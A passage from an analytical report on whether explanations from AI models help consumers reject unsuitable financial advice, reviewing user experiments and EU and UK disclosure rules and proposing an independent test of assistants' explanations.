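Kim and colleagues tested explanations and sources separately. Their 308 participants answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta gave an answer alone, with an explanation written by ChatGPT, with three links, or with both an explanation and links.

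| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with correct answers | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Agreed with wrong answers | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |
| Discrimination (percentage points) | −11 | −5 | 5 | 3 |

Explanations raised agreement with both correct and wrong answers. Agreement with correct answers rose more, but the difference could be due to chance. Sources on their own raised agreement with correct answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.002). The negative figures arise because the researchers chose questions whose wrong answers sound plausible.

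The sources were real pages with mostly accurate information, so participants who opened one could often see that Theta was wrong. When Theta gave a wrong answer with sources, participants who opened one were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, although more careful participants may have been more likely to click. Real assistants' links are less reliable. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation of AI search engines that found frequent inaccurate citations and unsupported statements.

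Sources would also help Anna with only part of her problem. She could learn from a link that shares often lose value over two years, which she needs to know to object to the 70%. But she still couldn't find out from an outside page whether the assistant had taken her flat into account.

People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, as three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers did. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants still agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that came with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent (p = 0.002). The contradictions occurred naturally and affected only three questions, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the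 difference.

Palod and colleagues compared types of explanation on harder questions. They asked high-school graduates to judge an AI's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

| What came with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discrimination (percentage points) |
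|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 6 |
| Arguments for the answer | 74% | 58% | 16 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66% | 51% | 15 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 21 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, discrimination between right and wrong answers was higher with every type of explanation than with none, and the full trace did as well as the arguments for and against. The paper concludes that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that traces and one-sided arguments merely persuaded them, which is a sharper contrast than these figures support. The groups were also too small to settle the matter. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so the margin of error for a change in discrimination is about 19 points, and the largest improvement was 15.

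People shown the two-sided version did accept wrong answers least often, which matters most when following bad advice is costly. Anna can easily try it by asking an assistant for the best case against its own recommendation. The assistant might well say that shares could fall just before she buys the flat, and she could check that risk against her plans.

### Whether people use the chance to ask

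Unlike a chart, an assistant can answer a client's questions. This should help her spot when the algorithm has ignored a relevant fact, which was the fault that people in the FCA's credit experiment found hardest to notice. Anna could ask, "What happens to the flat if shares fall by 30%?" But she has to think of the question first, and a fluent explanation may leave her feeling that she has nothing to ask.

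Participants in Kim and colleagues' study could write a follow-up question to Theta, although they would not see a reply. When Theta was wrong, 65% wrote a question if it had given only an answer, compared with 28% if it had also given an explanation. The explanations also made people more confident, whether Theta was right or wrong.

Asking the assistant follow-up questions may not help much either. In an earlier part of the study, 16 people answered three questions each with ChatGPT, then tried again after seeing examples of useful follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or telling it that it was wrong. They kept the same answer in 44 of 47 cases and corrected a wrong answer in the other three. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. The study was small and exploratory, but it suggests that a second round of explanation from the same assistant can reassure people without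 making them more accurate.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 368,644 user replies to chatbot answers that contained a checkable claim or recommendation. The replies came from two collections of real conversations that users had shared publicly or agreed to contribute. A language model classified each reply. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, disputed the answer or offered a correction. In the rest, the user went ahead without any visible check.

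That figure does not count people who checked elsewhere, and most of the conversations were not about money, a subject on which people may be more careful. It is also an average, and conversations varied widely. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, more than 70% of the exchanges contained a check or challenge.

The assistants rarely gave users anything they could check. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, while 1.3% included a web address. The software that detected these appeals made mistakes, so Biswas and Lin estimate that there were between 10 and 20 appeals for each web address. The data end in October 2025, and assistants may now link to sources more often.

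Even when links are available, many people ignore them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one, whereas 86% of young investors told the FCA that they understood the need to check sources. This suggests that far more people know they should check sources than actually do, although only trivia was at stake in the experiment.

### Which robo-advice findings carry over

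The finding that carries over best is that users' satisfaction and trust are poor guides to the quality of advice. Participants in Takayanagi and colleagues' study were keener to use the adviser that guided them worse, and participants in the FCA's study were keener to use chatbots after choosing worse accounts with them. Hildebrand and Bergner found that a friendly chat makes investors more willing to accept unsuitable portfolios. This probably applies to assistants too, since they are designed to be conversational and can adapt their tone to the user in ways a scripted chat could not.

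There is also good evidence, though not from investment advice, that an assistant's reasons lead people to accept more wrong answers. Kim and colleagues found this with trivia questions. In He and colleagues' loan experiment, people who used a language-model chat kept only 11% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong. The size of the effect for investment advice is unknown, because none of the experiments with language models as investment advisers compared good and bad recommendations with and without reasons.

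The French trial's finding that an explanation barely changed acceptance is weaker evidence about assistants, because the explanation was a chart added separately to the recommendation and it described average clients. An assistant gives its reasons and recommendation in the same few paragraphs and can refer to the user's own job, savings and plans. The Korean pension experiment used advice written by language models, but everyone saw fixed text with nothing about themselves, so it can't show how people would respond to advice in a personal conversation.

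Findings about how people check a displayed calculation apply least to chatbots and general assistants. Almost everyone in the FCA's credit experiment caught a wrong figure when the explanation reported the figure the algorithm had used. An assistant's explanation may not show what its advice was based on, so it could restate Anna's horizon correctly and still give advice suited to someone with 20 years to wait. A firm could avoid this by calculating the portfolio with ordinary software, using the language model only to put the result into words, and checking that the wording matches the calculation.

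### When errors are rarer but harder to catch

The models in these experiments are much weaker than the assistants people now use. One argument is that explanations become less useful as a safeguard as models improve, because the models stop making obvious mistakes, such as contradicting their own figures, leaving errors that only an expert would notice. Users also get used to good answers and stop checking.

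The second part follows from the cost-benefit account of checking. A reliable check was worth €100 to Anna when she expected one recommendation in 20 to be unsuitable. If only one in 200 is unsuitable, the same check is worth €10. If she would also notice only one in ten of those errors, it is worth €1, and she may not think it worth spending even five minutes on checking.

An assistant that makes fewer errors could leave users better off even if they reject a smaller share of its bad advice. Suppose a weaker assistant gives bad advice in 10 of 100 cases and users reject 40% of it, so they accept bad advice in 6 cases. A stronger assistant gives bad advice in 2 of 100 cases and users reject 10% of it, so they accept bad advice in 1.8 cases on average. Users are worse off with the stronger assistant only if each error they accept does more than about three times as much harm. That is possible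 if the rare errors concern complicated matters such as pensions or tax, where people have more to lose and are less likely to notice a mistake.

The evidence for the argument is indirect. Kim and colleagues expect contradictions to have little or no effect when they are hard to detect, for example in a long answer that requires specialist knowledge. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw no explanation judged 80% of answers correctly when they thought they knew the solution, but only 47% when they could not solve the problem. If stronger models fail mainly on difficult questions, more users will be unable to solve the problem themselves. Neither experiment tested whether users catch fewer of a stronger model's errors than a weaker model's.

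The argument also applies better to faulty reasoning than to missing facts. A stronger assistant is less likely to recommend 70% in shares to someone who has just mentioned buying a flat, and more likely to ask about such plans. But if Anna doesn't mention the money she owes her parents and the assistant doesn't ask, even an excellent model may give her unsuitable advice. She could catch that error without any expertise if the assistant stated what it had assumed about her debts.

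## What explanation rules should require of AI assistants

A rule could require an assistant to state what it has assumed about a client's debts. Most existing rules are much less specific and require reasons, adequate explanations or meaningful information. Lawmakers have wanted explanations to help clients decide, let people contest decisions, and leave a record for supervisors. An explanation can fail at one of these purposes and still serve another.

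### Three purposes of a duty to explain

| Purpose | Who reads the explanation | When | What it has to contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping a client decide | The client | Before she signs | Facts she can compare with her own life |
| Letting her contest a decision | The client, or someone helping her | After a firm has decided something about her | The grounds for the decision and what would have changed it |
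| Leaving a record | A supervisor, ombudsman or court | Months or years later | The exact inputs, the version of the software and its output |

Most experiments on explained advice test whether the explanations improve people's decisions. Robex found no sign that they did, but it didn't test whether explanations are useful as records. Anna's rationale didn't help her, but it could help an ombudsman a great deal because, together with her questionnaire, it shows that the firm knew about the flat and justified the portfolio without mentioning it.

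In the UK credit experiment, participants had to choose whether to challenge a decision, and those who saw the exact decision rule did worse. But participants worked alone and quickly. A real applicant can take the rule to a debt adviser or a lawyer, who may see at once that it is unreasonable.

The reasons an assistant shows on the screen record what the user read, not how the model reached its answer. A supervisor would also need the whole conversation, any facts the assistant had stored about the user, the provider's hidden instructions and the model version. The supervisor could then put Anna's question to the model 100 times with the flat included and 100 times with it left out, and see whether the recommendation changed. But providers would have to keep people's private conversations about money, so a rule would need to limit how long they could store them.

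### The rules in December 2026

Under MiFID II, a firm that advises a retail client on investments must normally give her a suitability report before the transaction. A supplementary 2017 EU regulation requires the report to outline the advice and explain how it suits her objectives and circumstances, with reference to how long she wants to invest, her knowledge and experience, her attitude to risk and her capacity for loss. The European Parliament's rejection of the reform directive in November 2026 left this duty unchanged. Anna's rationale would not meet the rule because it omits her two-year horizon.

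The Insurance Distribution Directive similarly requires an adviser to explain why a particular product would best meet the customer's demands and needs. The French rules that Robex tested are based on this directive.

Neither law covers every conversation about money. MiFID II defines investment advice as a personal recommendation about particular financial instruments. "Put 70% in shares and 30% in bonds" probably falls outside that definition because it doesn't name an instrument. "Put €28,000 into this fund" could fall inside it if the provider gives such recommendations as a business.

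Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), explanations are mainly meant to help people contest decisions. When a firm makes a significant decision about someone by purely automated means, that person has a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. Where the law permits such decisions, the person can usually also contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. The EU's Court of Justice spelled out what the information must contain in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to the personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The court suggested that a firm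 might instead explain to what extent different data would have led to a different result. If the firm claims that the information includes trade secrets, it must show the material to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

An assistant that recommends a portfolio doesn't decide anything about Anna, so this right probably doesn't cover its advice. She can still use the GDPR to ask the provider for the personal data it holds about her.

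Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when an organisation uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not investment advice. Article 86's start date is 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules it depends on, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Such a delay would leave the right with little to apply to in the meantime.

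Directive 2023/2673, which has applied since 19 June 2026, covers financial contracts that consumers make at a distance. The seller must explain the contract well enough for the consumer to judge whether it fits her needs and financial situation. If the seller uses online tools such as chatbots, she can ask to deal with a person before signing. Where a more specific EU law has its own rules on explanations, those apply instead.

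The UK's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, is the only one of these rules that addresses whether an explanation works. Firms' communications must equip customers to make effective and properly informed decisions, and firms must test important communications where appropriate. According to Financial Institutions News' *FCA sets out good practice for consumer understanding outcome*, the FCA surveyed 38 firms in September 2025 and counted testing both before and after launch as good practice, though it expects less of smaller firms. But a test that shows customers understand a text may not show whether they would reject bad advice that came with it.

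| Rule | Main purpose | Does it reach a general AI assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| MiFID II suitability report | Deciding, and leaving a record | Only if the provider recommends particular investments to individuals as a business |
| Insurance Distribution Directive | Deciding | Only if the provider distributes insurance |
| GDPR rules on automated decisions | Contesting | Probably not when the assistant only advises |
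| AI Act, Article 86 | Contesting | Not for investment advice |
| Directive 2023/2673 | Deciding | Only if the provider sells the financial service |
| UK Consumer Duty | Deciding | Only if a regulated firm offers the assistant |

A bank that builds its own adviser on a language model has the same duties as it would with any other software. The gap in the rules affects people who, like Anna, ask a general assistant instead.

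### The UK regulator's review

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to study how AI could change retail finance by 2030. His review was published on 6 July 2026 and makes seven recommendations to the board (FCA, *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*, 2026). *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) concludes that the existing framework remains sound and doesn't need replacing. Mills places uses of AI on a scale according to the human's role, from operating a tool to merely observing it. He thinks existing rules still work when an AI compares options and a person decides, as in Anna's situation, but come under strain when the AI prepares or takes the actions itself.

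General assistants are the main exception. Mills recommends that the FCA review how people use them for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and finish within three to six months, by early January 2027. The review would cover legal questions such as where guidance becomes advice in a conversation, and when a general-purpose tool counts as giving advice by way of business. The FCA could then amend its guidance, ask the government to change the scope of regulation, or change nothing. For the longer term, he suggests stronger powers, including under the "designated activities" regime, which lets the Treasury bring a specific activity under regulation without requiring full authorisation.

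The FCA responded on 19 October in a speech by Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, titled *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the FCA is including six of the seven recommendations in its current work. General-purpose chatbots remain outside its remit, but tools built to give financial advice would probably fall inside it. Rusu asked the providers of general tools for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" (also quoted in Grice's *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*, 2026) but set no deadline.

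On the same day, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice that adds no new requirements. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, complains that it does little to clarify what the regulator expects. Three days later, an FCA head of department told Professional Adviser that the regulator would not press for new legislation (*FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, 2026). That position is hard to reconcile with the stronger powers Mills suggested, and it makes guidance the more likely result of any review.

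On 24 November the FCA added *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for AI that acts on a customer's behalf. It addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the regulator warned firms to communicate transparently.

Some lawyers think the FCA already has the power to act. Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, disputes the FCA's view that users of general-purpose AI receive no regulated advice. If a court agreed with him, some providers would need authorisation and would have to follow the advice rules.

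The disclaimers Rusu asked for could correct the common mistaken belief that a regulator protects people who follow a chatbot's advice. They are unlikely to help anyone spot a bad recommendation, because Anna can't use a disclaimer that appears under every answer to tell which answers are wrong. The general warning in Hildebrand and Bergner's experiment made no clear difference either.

### A general duty to give reasons

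The simplest proposal would require an assistant to give reasons whenever it recommends a financial product or portfolio. Supporters can argue that a person risking her savings deserves to know the reasons, whether or not she uses them well. The requirement could also improve the advice. An adviser who has to write a sentence about Anna's two-year horizon may realise that putting 70% in shares is indefensible. An assistant that has to address the horizon before choosing a portfolio might likewise recommend a different one. The experiments can't rule this out, because nearly all of them gave people the same advice with and without reasons.

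But general assistants already give reasons without being asked, so requiring reasons would change little. Reasons can also do harm. In the loan and trivia experiments, they made people more likely to accept wrong answers and less likely to ask questions. A provider could also meet the rule by giving reasons as selective as those the robo-advisor gave Anna.

MiFID II requires the text to mention the investment term and capacity for loss, so the provider can't leave them out. The provider can still explain them away, as the assistant did when it told Anna that bonds would provide stability. A duty to give reasons is therefore useful mainly for keeping records and contesting advice, when someone other than a hurried client will read the reasons.

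### A duty to show facts the user can check

A narrower duty would require specific facts instead of an argument. For Anna, the assistant might have to show this alongside its recommendation:

| Item | What Anna would see |
|---|---|
| Facts used | €40,000, needed in 2 years for a flat |
| Assumptions | No debts and no other large expenses |
| Possible loss | If shares fell by 30% and bonds held their value, you would have €31,600 left |
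| Charges | €200 a year, and no payment to us from the fund company |
| Effect of your flat purchase on this advice | None: we would recommend the same without it |

Anna could compare every line with something she knows. She could see that the possible loss would leave her €8,400 short when she came to buy. The last line resembles the explanation that the Court of Justice suggested. It shows when a relevant fact made no difference to the advice, which is the fault that people find hardest to see.

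The experiments support parts of this proposal. People were good at catching a wrong figure, and sources on their own made them less likely to accept wrong answers. The evidence for the rest is weaker, because many people in the UK credit experiment failed to notice an ignored fact even when their explanation listed it. No experiment has tested a panel like Anna's on investment advice.

Such a panel also has to be accurate, so a rule should require the provider to generate these lines with ordinary software, not the language model. The provider can calculate the loss and the charges from the recommended portfolio. It can fill in the last line by running the question several times with and without the flat. That takes more computing, but it tests what the model does instead of relying on the model's account of itself.

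Charges matter more as providers look for ways to earn money. Mills expects providers to adopt subscription tiers, referral arrangements and paid placement, any of which could influence what an assistant recommends. Telling people only that the provider earns a commission may not help much, because they often don't know how to adjust for a conflict of interest. Showing Anna a cheaper fund with the same holdings would give her an alternative she could choose.

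The panel could also mislead people. Anna's colleague, who is saving to retire in thirty years, would see the same possible loss and might turn down a portfolio that suits him. Designers can't tell in advance whether the line on losses will protect more people than it wrongly scares off.

### Liability instead of explanation

Some would drop the duty to explain and make the provider pay for bad advice. PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* (2026) points out that financial regulation grew up around a licensed adviser who owes the client a duty of care and carries professional indemnity insurance. A general assistant offers neither. Liability would put the cost of an error on the provider, which is best able to prevent it. Anna told the assistant about the flat, so its provider could have checked the recommendation against her time horizon before she saw it. She would not have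 to read or understand an explanation, or think of the right question, and friendly wording would not remove her claim.

If people accept bad advice whether or not it comes with reasons, as the evidence on explanations suggests, a system that relies on them to reject it will leave many of them unprotected.

Liability also has problems. Anna would have to prove what the assistant told her, that the advice was unsuitable at the time, and that she would have done something safer without it. Many people with smaller losses would never try. If one harmed user in 20 won full compensation, providers would pay only 5% of the losses their bad advice caused, an average of €420 for each loss of €8,400. Claims would also depend more on market movements than on the quality of the advice. Someone with an unsuitable portfolio has no loss to claim for if shares rise, while people who received sound advice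 may sue after a crash.

Providers might respond by refusing to discuss investments at all. According to Mills, only 9% of UK consumers use traditional financial advice, so many people would go back to having no advice. A provider might also defend itself by arguing that Anna read and accepted the assumptions in its explanation.

The law currently offers her little protection. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses such as hers. In 2025, the Commission withdrew its separate proposal for an AI liability directive. National contract and negligence law may help, but the provider will usually state in its terms that the assistant doesn't give financial advice.

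A liability rule would still require some kinds of explanation. A court can't judge whether the advice suited Anna without knowing what information the assistant had, so the rule must include a duty to keep records.

### A duty to test explanations on bad advice

A regulator could instead let providers choose the form of the explanation and require evidence that it works. Each provider would show people good and bad recommendations with its usual explanation, then publish the acceptance rate for each kind. This would reward whatever helps users tell good recommendations from bad ones, whether a panel of facts, an argument against the recommendation or no explanation. It would also expose explanations that merely persuade people to accept recommendations, good or bad.

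UK firms already have to test communications under the Consumer Duty, and the FCA's AI Lab lets them try out AI systems with the regulator. The proposal would add planted bad advice and a published result.

Providers could object that people behave differently in a test. That is fair, so a good result does not prove that users are safe. A bad result is still informative, because participants who expect some mistakes and accept them anyway are unlikely to do better at home. Providers could also object that models change every few months, but that is a reason to repeat the test after major updates. A third objection is cost, which matters for a small firm. But if each participant received €8, paying 2,000 people would cost €16,000, a trivial amount for the company behind a widely used assistant.

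The more serious risk is that providers could game the test. A provider that chose its own errors would plant obvious ones, so an independent body should write the cases, keep them secret and use equally difficult ones for every provider.

### A test for one assistant

The independent body could start by collecting unsuitable recommendations that the assistant gave to invented clients, so that the errors and the reasons are the assistant's own. Two qualified advisers would confirm that each recommendation was clearly outside the range that suited the client. The body would then choose equal numbers of recommendations with each of four faults: a wrong figure, an ignored fact, a higher cost than an equivalent fund, and a false assumption about something the client had not mentioned.

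Each of the 2,000 participants would then play five clients in turn. For each one, a participant would:

1. read a short account of the client's life, including many details that don't matter;
2. answer a few unrelated questions, so that the important detail is no longer fresh;
3. read the assistant's recommendation and ask any follow-up questions, which the live assistant would answer;
4. accept the recommendation, or reject it and choose something else.

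Participants would see four suitable recommendations and one unsuitable one in random order, without knowing how many were unsuitable. Half the participants would see the assistant's usual explanation with every recommendation, and the other half would see only the recommendation. Both groups could ask questions, including why the assistant made a recommendation, because an explanation might help people directly but still leave them worse off overall if it discouraged them from asking.

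Participants would start with €2, gain 25 cents for accepting a suitable recommendation and lose €1 for accepting an unsuitable one. This builds in the assumption that accepting bad advice does four times as much harm as accepting good advice does good.

The assistant's explanation would pass if it met both of these conditions, compared with the recommendation alone:

- acceptance of unsuitable advice falls by at least 10 percentage points;
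- acceptance of suitable advice falls by no more than 2 points.

These limits come from the break-even calculation. Suppose that 5 of every 100 recommendations are unsuitable. An explanation that barely meets the limits prevents 0.5 acceptances of bad advice, which saves 2 units of harm. It also prevents 1.9 acceptances of good advice, which loses 1.9 units, leaving a net gain to users of 0.1 units. A regulator that expected more bad advice, or worse harm from it, could allow a larger fall in acceptance of good advice.

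With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error for the change in acceptance of unsuitable advice is at most about 4.4 points, so a measured fall of 10 points would be very unlikely to arise by chance. For a single kind of fault, with 250 people in each group, the margin is about 9 points. Providers should still publish results for each fault, since an explanation could lower average acceptance while helping people catch only wrong figures.

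The table applies the criterion to explanations A and B from the worked example, and to an explanation C that consists mostly of warnings.

| | Recommendation alone | Explanation A | Explanation B | Explanation C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable advice accepted | 60% | 75% | 75% | 48% |
| Unsuitable advice accepted | 40% | 55% | 25% | 20% |
| Discrimination (percentage points) | 20 | 20 | 50 | 28 |
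| Result | – | Fails | Passes | Fails |

Explanation C helps people tell good advice from bad, but it fails because it leads too many people to reject good advice. If 5 of 100 recommendations were unsuitable, it would prevent 4 units of harm but lose 11.4 units of benefit.

An explanation can pass even if users still accept most bad advice, for example if acceptance falls from 90% to 80%. The independent body should therefore also publish how often the assistant gave the invented clients unsuitable advice. An assistant that seldom errs can leave fewer people with unsuitable portfolios than one that errs often, even if its users catch a smaller share of its errors.
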